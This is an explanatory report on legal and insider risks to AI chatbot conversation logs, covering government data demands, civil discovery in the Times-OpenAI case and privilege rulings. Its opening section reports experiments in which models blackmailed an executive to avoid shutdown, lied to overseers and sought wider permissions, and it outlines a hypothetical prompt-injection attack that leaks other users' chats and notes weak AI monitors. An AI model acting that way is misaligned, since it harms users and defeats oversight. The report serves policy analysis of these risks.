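AI models increasingly have access to sensitive information. They run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and agents that its staff create through GenAI.mil may work with some of its most sensitive unclassified data. Evidence of harmful behaviour by models comes mostly from experiments, in which they have sabotaged tasks, lied to their overseers and secretly tried to gain wider permissions. In one experiment, which Anthropic published in 2025, researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having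 an affair. Many models blackmailed him by threatening to expose the affair, and the two most prone to this did so in 96% of runs.

That result is especially relevant to stored conversations because the model found a personal secret in ordinary correspondence and used it as leverage. But the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and the models tested are now more than a year old. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests do not necessarily predict behaviour in real use. They also note that a model can make mistakes without having a misaligned goal, such as sending a sensitive file to the wrong recipient.

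The memo's main criticism is that most US insider-risk policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that vet and monitor staff may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that models could therefore pose a greater risk than people. They recommend testing each model in conditions like those of its actual job, monitoring it continuously so that the agency can block harmful actions, and adding restrictions that still work if the model evades both the tests and the monitoring. They also want agencies to specify which behaviour should lead them to revoke a model's access.

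Models and human insiders pose different risks, so the memo overstates their similarity when it calls them "functionally indistinguishable." A foreign government cannot bribe a model or threaten its family, and a company can record every command an agent issues. However, an outsider may be able to manipulate a model with text alone, and conversation logs consist largely of text written by outsiders. If a provider let an agent that sorts user complaints look up old chats, an attacker could write a complaint with hidden instructions to find another user's conversations and include them in the reply. A model might follow these instructions, even though a human reader would find them strange. This example is hypothetical, but researchers have demonstrated the technique, called prompt injection, against many AI products.

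Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. The earlier calculation assumed that 300 employees decide independently whether to spy, so recruiting one would leave 299 honest colleagues. If 300 agents run on the same model, instructions that deceive one may well deceive all of them. Agents could also steal data faster than people. Alzabarah allegedly took about six months to open 6,000 accounts, but an agent with the right credentials might copy the same records in minutes.

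Providers face this risk on their own networks, and OpenAI's models have compromised parts of the company's research systems during testing. Providers can adapt their controls for staff to agents. They can give an agent repairing a database credentials that expire when the task ends, and made-up records when it doesn't need real ones. They can also require a person to approve any request to read more than a few conversations. Monitoring is harder because agents can produce far more log entries than people can read, so a provider will probably need another model to check them. If that model is a copy of the agent, it may miss the same hidden instruction that the agent missed.

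A provider could also replace reviewers like those in Project Lily with a model. Far fewer people would then see private conversations, but one system would have access to all the material previously divided among hundreds of contractors.

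## Government demands for user data

In 2015, Saudi police sent emergency requests to Twitter through the kind of official channel that large online companies keep for governments. AI providers have similar channels. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are American companies, so US law largely determines what police and intelligence agencies can obtain from them, even when the user lives elsewhere.

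US law distinguishes between requests for content, which includes prompts, uploaded files and the model's replies, and requests for non-content data, which includes account details such as a name, an email address or payment records.

### The US ladder of legal process

Investigators usually have to meet a higher standard of proof to obtain more user data. Intelligence agencies have separate powers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and a special court oversees their use in secret.

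| Demand | Who approves it, and on what standard | What it yields | Whether the user finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency, if the data is relevant to an investigation; usually no judge | Name, address, payment details, login times | Usually, unless a court forbids the provider to tell |
| Court order | A judge, on specific facts showing reasonable grounds to think the data is relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Fuller account records, such as a history of sessions | Usually, unless a court forbids the provider to tell |
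| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause: a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | Prompts, files and replies | Usually, unless a court forbids the provider to tell |
| Emergency request | The provider, if it believes in good faith that someone risks death or serious injury | What the provider judges necessary, including conversations | Often only afterwards |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official, who certifies relevance to a terrorism or espionage investigation; no judge | Limited details of the user's identity | Rarely, because most letters impose secrecy |
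| Individual FISA order | The FISA court, on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Conversations and account data | Almost never |
| Section 702 directive | The FISA court approves general procedures each year; agencies choose the targets | Conversations and account data of foreigners abroad | Almost never |

An agency normally cannot use a subpoena to obtain conversations, but it can obtain a user's name, which may be all it wants if the user is an anonymous critic of the government. Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security can issue administrative subpoenas themselves. EFF, a digital-rights group, notes that a company can refuse one, and the agency must then drop it or persuade a judge to enforce it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement sent nearly 500 administrative subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020. According to EFF, the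 agency has withdrawn some of its subpoenas after users or companies challenged them.

If an agency subpoenaed the account of the sales director from the first section, it would learn who paid for the account and when the director logged in. It would need a warrant to read the lowest price the firm could accept.

OpenAI (2026) promises in its data request policy to tell users about a demand before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or notice could put someone in danger. Without notice, a user cannot challenge the demand, and the provider may have little reason to fight on the user's behalf. But a suspect who receives notice might destroy evidence, so courts can order a provider to stay silent.

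A government agency can send an AI provider a preservation request, which, unlike a preservation order, does not need a judge's approval. The provider must then keep a copy of the user's data for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant, and the agency can extend this by another 90 days. Deleting chats after the provider receives the request may therefore not keep them from the agency.

No US law compels a provider to answer an emergency request. OpenAI asks the requesting agency to explain why it has no time to obtain legal process. This caution is sensible because in 2021 criminals posing as police obtained user data from Apple and Meta with forged emergency requests.

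### The Stored Communications Act

Most of the rules for police demands come from the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It forbids online services from voluntarily giving their customers' communications to the government, with exceptions such as emergencies, and specifies what an agency needs to compel disclosure. But it covers only two kinds of service, which Congress defined based on the technology of the time: electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, as email companies do, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public.

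A chatbot fits neither description neatly, because the user writes to the company's own machine and no other person receives the message. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks the Act applies anyway. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), Pfefferkorn cites the surveillance experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who conclude from the Act's legislative history that a prompt is the "contents" of a communication even without a human recipient. Pfefferkorn adds that for over 20 years courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. A model's reply would also count as content.

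The Act's wording offers a counterargument. Its rules for compelling content from remote computing services cover material that a company holds solely to store or process it for the customer, and exclude companies that the customer has authorised to use the material for other services. A provider that trains new models on consumer chats arguably has such authority. If courts accepted this, and also decided that a chatbot is not a communication service, people with ordinary consumer accounts could have less protection than companies whose contracts rule out training.

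Federal investigators seem to agree with Pfefferkorn. Their 2025 application for a warrant against OpenAI cited the Act's provisions for both kinds of service. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that the Act applies, but admits the agent may have copied the wording from an old application for someone's email.

If the Act did not apply, it would not stop a provider from volunteering conversations to an agency, and an agency could try to obtain them with a subpoena. Company policy would then matter a great deal. OpenAI says it gives US law enforcement content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies. Pfefferkorn finds xAI's policy more ambiguous because xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

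These policies go further than the Act, whose text lets agencies obtain some stored content without a warrant. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email. Large technology companies then began to insist on warrants nationwide.

### The third-party doctrine after Carpenter and Chatrie

*Warshak* rested on the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In the 1970s the Supreme Court had held that the amendment does not protect information people voluntarily give to a third party, such as their bank records or the telephone numbers they dial. Applied strictly, this third-party doctrine would leave every prompt unprotected, because the user has given it to the provider.

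The Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of location records from a phone company, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. It reached the same conclusion about location data held by Google in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. The police had requested only two hours of data, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026).

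Okello Chatrie, a bank robber, had opted in to Google's location history. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court's 6–3 majority that phone users do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Asking a chatbot about a symptom is now an ordinary use of a phone, and doing so can reveal more about a person than two hours of their movements would. But the Court ruled only on location data. A prosecutor could argue that a phone records its position in the background, whereas someone who types a prompt intends the company to receive it. *Warshak* suggests this argument should fail, since people also type emails knowing that a company will store them, but some judges may still accept it. Before the ruling in *Chatrie*, Pfefferkorn predicted that it would not settle the question for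 AI, because many lower courts had read *Carpenter* narrowly.

### Section 702 and foreign users

The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners outside the United States. Under Section 702 of FISA, intelligence agencies can target them without a separate court order for each person. The FISA court approves the agencies' procedures once a year. The agencies then select targets by email address or phone number and direct US companies to hand over the targets' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

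A target need not be suspected of any crime. FISA's definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to US foreign affairs, so an official at an allied country's trade ministry could qualify as a target. If that official used an American chatbot to prepare for negotiations with the US, an intelligence agency would obviously want the conversations. A directive can also cover communications over several months, so the provider might have to copy new prompts as they arrived. Deleting old prompts quickly would then give the official little protection.

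Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire, and that the FISA court can still punish companies that disobey them. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours reform, says a company that stopped complying would risk heavy fines. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that the current authorisation runs until 17 March 2027. If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target after that, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

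Members of both parties want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office, perhaps by adding it to the annual defence bill. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include it. The government estimates that over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702 (reported in Michigan Public, 2026). This shows how much the agencies use the power, but not how much they would lose if they needed individual orders.

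The main dispute is over Americans' messages. When an American writes to a foreign target, the agencies collect the American's messages too, and the FBI can search the collection for them without a warrant. By the FBI's own count, such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Senator Ron Wyden and civil-liberties groups want Congress to require a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that this requirement would not protect users abroad.

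An agency collecting a foreign target's chatbot conversations would acquire Americans' data differently, because a chat has no second correspondent. The data would mostly be material the target had pasted or uploaded, such as an offer from an American supplier that might never have used the chatbot.

### What the companies' figures show

OpenAI publishes the number of government requests it receives in each six-month period. The percentages below are the share of requests that led it to disclose data. The table omits the first half of 2025.

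| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (62%) | 8 (75%) | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (75%) | 13 (77%) | 1 (100%) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (65%) | 75 (83%) | 10 (10%) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

OpenAI reported disclosing the contents of 11 accounts in the first half of 2024 and 17 in the second half. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed the contents of 84 accounts and non-content data for another 307. It rejected or could not answer about a third of non-content requests in that period and nine of the ten emergency requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* includes the 2026 figures but no disclosure rates for them.

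Total requests rose 4.4-fold, from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 309 a year later. Most of this increase could reflect ChatGPT's growing popularity, since its weekly users quadrupled in the year to August 2025, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Content requests grew faster, 5.8-fold, but from only 13.

Government requests to OpenAI for user data rose to 794 in the first half of 2026, 2.6 times the previous half-year's total. Growth in users probably explains only a small part of the increase. ChatGPT already had 800 million weekly users in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), and a later count put the number above 900 million. Publicity may explain more. When the first known warrant for ChatGPT data became public in October 2025, Pfefferkorn predicted that other investigators would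 make similar requests once they learned what OpenAI could provide.

OpenAI still receives few government requests for user data. In the first half of 2026, it received about one content request for every six million users. Google received 28,622 subpoenas in the first half of 2025, according to EFF. That is 46 times the number of non-content requests OpenAI received a year later.

Anthropic receives far fewer government requests and reported none for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests and provided data for seven (35%). Agencies asked it to preserve the data of 29 accounts, which suggests that more warrants may have followed. Anthropic's transparency page, last updated in July 2026, lists no report on government requests for 2026.

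Both companies leave national-security demands out of these counts because US law allows companies to publish them only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 such demands for the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for 2024, after a mandatory one-year delay. The true number could be zero at both companies, but at the top of OpenAI's range, these demands would have affected about three times as many accounts as the 84 whose contents it disclosed to ordinary investigators.

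The counts also exclude what providers report on their own initiative or under a general legal duty. US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, and OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. OpenAI also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which is more than the number of content requests it received in the previous six months. Plaintiffs suing over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, accuse the company of failing to make such a referral.

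### Demands that start from a prompt

*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) revealed the first known US warrant for ChatGPT user data. Homeland Security investigators in Maine wanted to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that carried child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The agent had no name or account to investigate, but the shared text probably appeared in only one account.

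A court ordered OpenAI to find that account and hand over the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and the authorities arrested a suspect. The prompts, which Gizmodo noted seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes, were useful only because they were distinctive.

Police normally begin with a suspect, show probable cause about that person and ask for the person's data. The FBI did this when it used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. When a demand starts from a prompt, the provider has to search many people's conversations, and whoever typed the matching words becomes a suspect. Lawyers call this a reverse warrant. Google has received many of them, seeking data on everyone who searched for a particular phrase or whose phone was near a crime scene.

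The danger to innocent users depends on how rare the searched text is. Suppose one ChatGPT user in a million asks about a certain poison in a given month. With 900 million users, 900 accounts would match. If one belonged to a murderer, the police would also receive the names of 899 other people, many of them perhaps students or crime novelists. An average match would have about a 0.1% chance of being the murderer's, which is far below probable cause. But a long reply that ChatGPT generated for one user would probably match only that user's account.

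Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considered the Maine warrant properly limited for this reason, but warned that later warrants might not be. OpenAI requires a demand to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", and evidently accepted distinctive text as identification in the Maine case. Under the same rule, it could reject a demand based on a prompt that matches 900 accounts, but no public case shows whether it would.

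Courts have not settled how broad a reverse warrant can be. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that warrants for data on every phone in an area are "categorically prohibited by the Fourth Amendment", according to EFF. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court said that obtaining such data is a search but left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The legal scholar Paul Ohm argues that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorise reverse searches at all.

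A government could also use a broad prompt warrant for political purposes. To find the source of a leak, it might ask for every account that had asked for help contacting a particular journalist. This example is hypothetical, and a US judge should reject such a warrant, but Pfefferkorn worries that prosecutors will look for judges who are more willing to sign.

### The CLOUD Act as seen from Europe

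Moving conversation logs to a European data centre does not necessarily put them beyond the reach of US courts. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is. US investigators still need the same legal process as for data stored in the United States.

European law can forbid a disclosure that a US court orders, so a provider could have to break one law to obey the other. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The United Kingdom and Australia have agreements with the United States under the CLOUD Act, but the EU does not. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that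 US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's approval, though he said this had not happened.

OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. OpenAI's policy generally requires agencies outside Ireland to request these users' data through diplomatic or similar government channels. This gives European users additional legal protection, but it may not be enough, because a US court might conclude that the American parent controls the Irish company's logs if the parent's employees can open them.

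The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has given European authorities a similar power since August 2026. Authorities in one member state can order a provider operating in the EU to produce data, even if the data is stored elsewhere. A judge must approve an order for the content of communications, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Because the EU has this power, it is hard for Europeans to object to the CLOUD Act for its cross-border reach alone. The objection to Section 702 is stronger, because it allows surveillance without suspicion of a crime. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an earlier agreement on data transfers to the United States, partly because of Section 702.

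### China's National Intelligence Law

Chinese providers face a broader duty. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. The law sets no standard like probable cause and does not require court approval.

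Chinese officials point out that the law also requires agencies to respect human rights and act lawfully, and they deny asking companies to break other countries' laws. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends to business abroad, but this matters little for conversations stored in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, has said it stores its users' data there. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that the company shared user information with China's surveillance authorities, but offered no public evidence.

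China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the Chinese government's approval. European law similarly limits disclosure to American courts and police.

The risk comes from using a Chinese provider's service, not from the model itself. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, have released model weights that anyone can download. A machine-tool maker that runs one of these models on its own computers sends no conversations to DeepSeek or Moonshot. If it instead runs the model on servers rented from an American cloud company, US legal demands become the more relevant concern.

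An American citizen has much stronger legal protection against the US government than a Chinese citizen has against China's. The difference is smaller for an official in a third country, because both governments can secretly obtain a foreigner's conversations without showing a court any evidence of a crime. US providers can at least challenge a directive before the FISA court and publish the number of demands they receive in ranges, while Chinese providers offer no comparable check. The official's ministry would also have to consider which government is more likely to use the material against its country.

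### The case for access and proposed limits

The Maine case is also a good argument for government access. The administrator had used the dark web to stay anonymous, and a few lines of unrelated text gave investigators another way to identify them. Banks and phone companies have to produce evidence of serious crimes, and it would be odd to exempt AI providers just because their records are more revealing. In an emergency, such as a kidnapping, someone could die while police wait for a judge. Damien Diggs, a former US attorney, expects many more warrants like the one in Maine, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

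Most proposed limits would therefore make access harder without ending it. Congress could require a warrant for all government demands for AI conversations, so users would no longer depend on each provider's policy. EFF wants companies to make the Department of Homeland Security go to court before they comply with its administrative subpoenas. This would slow some legitimate investigations, but it would give a judge the chance to stop an attempt to unmask a critic.

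Pfefferkorn urges providers to refuse broad prompt warrants. A judge could also have the provider count the matching accounts before identifying anyone. Disclosure might be justified if only one account matched, but the police would need better evidence if 900 did. The provider would still have to search all its stored conversations, and a tool built for that would be valuable to an intruder, as the hacking of US wiretap systems has shown.

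A Senate bill on intelligence collection would require a warrant to search for Americans' data and would narrow the range of companies that must comply with Section 702. The narrower range could also benefit foreign users, but only if it excluded AI providers.

Keeping less data is the only one of these limits that works against every government. Geofence warrants, which demand data on every phone in an area, had grown to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received. Google then changed how it stored location histories, so that it could no longer answer them. When a US grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only the time the account was created and the date it last connected. An AI provider would find it harder to keep so little, because it also uses its logs to detect misuse, including crimes that police want to investigate.

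## Lawsuits, court disclosure and legal privilege

Companies and private citizens can also obtain stored conversations through the courts. In a US civil lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial, a process called discovery. If a provider is one of the parties, that evidence can include the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

### The order to keep deleted chats

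The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission. Other publishers and authors filed similar suits, and a federal court in New York is handling the cases together. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT repeats their articles in its replies, so they asked to see its conversations with users.

In January 2025 the plaintiffs complained that OpenAI was still deleting chats when users asked it to. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, gave the hypothetical example of a user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and deleted the evidence. On 13 May 2025 she issued a preservation order requiring OpenAI to keep, in a separate store, all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

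OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones could add little. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, replied that this assumed the deleted chats were similar to the rest. She had a point, because if people who got around the paywall were more likely to delete their chats, even a huge sample of the remaining chats would understate the copying. Nobody could identify those users in advance, so the order applied to nearly everyone.

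According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as ordinary API customers. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version and API customers with zero data retention. Large institutions with negotiated contracts therefore kept their deletion rights, but private users did not, even for chats about sensitive subjects such as an illness.

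The order stopped applying to new data on 26 September 2025 because the publishers and OpenAI agreed to end it. No higher court ruled that Wang had been wrong to issue it, so another judge could issue a similar order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also continue to preserve the chats of accounts linked to about 90 websites, most of them small news sites.

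OpenAI says the remaining store holds data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team can open it. The data begins a month before the order, presumably because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat. The company also says it can use the store only to meet legal obligations. A search warrant creates such an obligation, so the police could presumably obtain a deleted chat from the store.

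A lawsuit between two companies can thus suspend deletion for hundreds of millions of people who are not involved in it. Courts routinely order companies to keep evidence, but this is usually the company's own records. An AI provider's records are mostly its users' conversations, and any lawsuit about its model's output makes those conversations relevant. The programmer Simon Willison called the order a "massive competitive disadvantage" for OpenAI, since paying customers could move to a provider that was still free to delete their conversations as promised. A rival would lose that advantage if it were sued on similar grounds.

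### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also needed a way to search the chats that OpenAI had kept. OpenAI compresses old conversations before storing them, which leaves only a few details, such as the date, searchable. To find every chat that mentions the Times, it would have to decompress billions of them. Both sides therefore agreed to use a sample, but disagreed about its size.

The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025 and then asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. The sample covered consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business, education and API customers. OpenAI spent about two and a half months removing names, contact details and identifying numbers.

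In October 2025 the publishers demanded the entire sample. OpenAI said it had meant to hand over only the relevant conversations, and the publishers accused it of breaking an agreement. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, whether or not there had been an agreement. She thought the de-identification would adequately protect users' privacy, together with a protective order, which limits who can see evidence and how they can use it. She also pointed to a California case in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records to music publishers. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the judge in that case did not have to weigh users' privacy.

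In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) objected that the users had no part in the case and no opportunity to object. It argued that removing names does not always prevent someone from working out who wrote a chat, and that it leaves private material such as source code, trading strategies and medical details in place. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company's public account, is more reassuring, describing the same process as intended to remove identifying details "and other private information". OpenAI also noted that the Times had successfully resisted handing over its own staff's AI conversations, which it said contained confidential journalism.

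OpenAI's best argument was that few of the conversations were relevant. The publishers' own expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations related to their articles, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI proposed to find these by searching for keywords and matching strings of words, and to describe the rest with automated classifiers. It cited a 2010 appeals decision, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, which held that a judge should not have ordered the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls without first limiting it to the relevant ones.

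Wang thought the other 99.99% were also relevant because of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles is lawful "fair use", partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the news. The publishers were entitled to test that claim, and conversations unrelated to the news, such as one about a recipe, are evidence for it. National Law Review (2026) sides with the publishers on this point and describes the chats OpenAI wanted to produce as "cherry-picked".

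On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found she had adequately weighed privacy against relevance. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards she relied on: the smaller sample, the de-identification and the protective order. Stein also distinguished chats from private communications in general, writing that users had "voluntarily disclosed" them to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business.

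The judges gave too little weight to the alternatives. Keyword searches would have missed paraphrased articles, and the publishers had good reason not to let OpenAI choose the evidence. But a neutral expert could have run the searches on OpenAI's computers and checked the classifiers against a few thousand conversations, without giving either side's lawyers access to 20 million.

Press accounts differ on how many conversations were involved. The sample contained 20 million conversations, at most about one in 1,000 of the "tens of billions" in storage, according to the court's orders and OpenAI's filings. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) mistakenly described the sample as the conversations of 20 million users, though frequent users could have several chats in it. If OpenAI had drawn one chat in 1,000 at random, someone with 500 chats would have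 had a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of having at least one in the sample. Techdirt was right that nobody had asked or notified the people whose chats were included.

OpenAI complied after Stein's ruling. It says its access controls prevent the Times from copying or printing data that is not directly relevant. The day after the ruling, Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the publishers had since asked for more, including deleted chats.

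In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these logs are more likely to contain copied articles because they date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently discovered them. The two orders together cover 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million that OpenAI had resisted producing in 2025.

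### Requests for one person's conversations

Most litigants want one particular person's conversations. OpenAI (2026) published its process for such civil requests in April. The request must come from one of two courts in California, or go through a California court if it starts elsewhere. It should identify the account, for instance by email address, because a name, phone number or IP address may not be enough. As with government demands, OpenAI says it will normally notify the user first. Requests about users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland must go to its Irish company.

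OpenAI may also refuse a request from someone who is suing the user and has not first tried to get the data from that user. Suppose the machine-tool maker's customer sues over the contract, and the customer's lawyers want to know what the sales director told ChatGPT about the price. They would first have to ask the firm and the director, who can open the chats and export them. OpenAI's copy matters if the director claims to have lost the chats. Deleting them to hide evidence would be risky, because courts can punish people who destroy evidence once they expect a lawsuit.

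The Stored Communications Act, which also governs police requests, does not let a private litigant use a subpoena to get the contents of messages from a provider. But this protects ChatGPT users only if the Act covers chatbots, which the courts have not settled.

### Privilege and work product

A conversation with a lawyer has much stronger protection. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of evidence if their purpose is to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on a witness. A client can lose the privilege by repeating the lawyer's advice to almost any outsider, but work product normally loses its protection only if someone discloses it to an opponent or makes it likely that an opponent will get it.

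In February 2026 a federal judge in New York considered whether either protection applies to conversations with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, which he denied. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, drawing partly on what his lawyers had told him. He later gave the reports to the lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

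Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them. He gave three reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege:

- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to others, including government regulators.
- Heppner did not use Claude to obtain legal advice in the relevant sense, since his lawyers had not told him to use it and Claude says it cannot give formal legal advice. Rakoff called this a closer question.

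Heppner's reports did not become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers, and he gave up any privilege in his lawyers' advice by typing it into Claude. Work-product protection did not apply either, because in Rakoff's view it exists to protect a lawyer's thinking, and Heppner had prepared the reports on his own initiative.

Email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages in response to legal demands, so Rakoff's second reason would imply that people lose the privilege by emailing their lawyers, which they do not. Rakoff's defenders can answer that an email company only carries a message to a lawyer, while Claude is the other party to the conversation. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* relies on the same comparison. This is a good answer, but it supports Rakoff's first reason and makes the privacy policy largely irrelevant.

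Rakoff suggested that if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as the lawyer's agent, as an accountant sometimes does. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* calls the main holding "unremarkable" and this suggestion the notable part. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions the decision left open, such as whether lawyers can protect their own use of AI and whether a non-public system would change the result. A business contract that forbids training and limits disclosure should at least weaken the argument that the user had no expectation of confidentiality.

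A federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* dates that decision to the same day as Rakoff's ruling from the bench. The plaintiff in this civil case had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to prepare. The court treated the material as work product and held that typing it into ChatGPT did not forfeit the protection, because doing so did not disclose it to an opponent.

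The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. A person without a lawyer has to do a lawyer's work, so protecting their preparation also fits Rakoff's view of what the rule is for. Rakoff never decided whether using Claude forfeits work-product protection, because he found that the protection had never existed. Oddly, someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have some protection, while someone who has one may have none if they ask a chatbot about the case without their lawyer telling them to.

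Even if Anthropic had deleted its copies, the agents would still have had the documents, because they found them among Heppner's own belongings. A user who keeps copies therefore risks both a search of their home or devices and a demand to the provider.

### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while the company was fighting the preservation order. He said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The argument for such a privilege is that people need to speak frankly to get useful help, and the law already protects frank conversations with certain professionals, even though courts lose some evidence as a result.

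The case is strongest for people who cannot afford those professionals. A tenant facing eviction may have only a chatbot to ask, without the confidentiality a company director has when asking a lawyer about a possible crime. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) criticise Rakoff's decision as a threat to the legal help that AI can provide, and ask what it would mean for a defendant who needs an AI translator to talk to a lawyer. A court could probably protect that conversation by treating the software as a necessary go-between, as it does a human interpreter. The tenant's questions would be harder to fit into the existing rules because no lawyer is involved.

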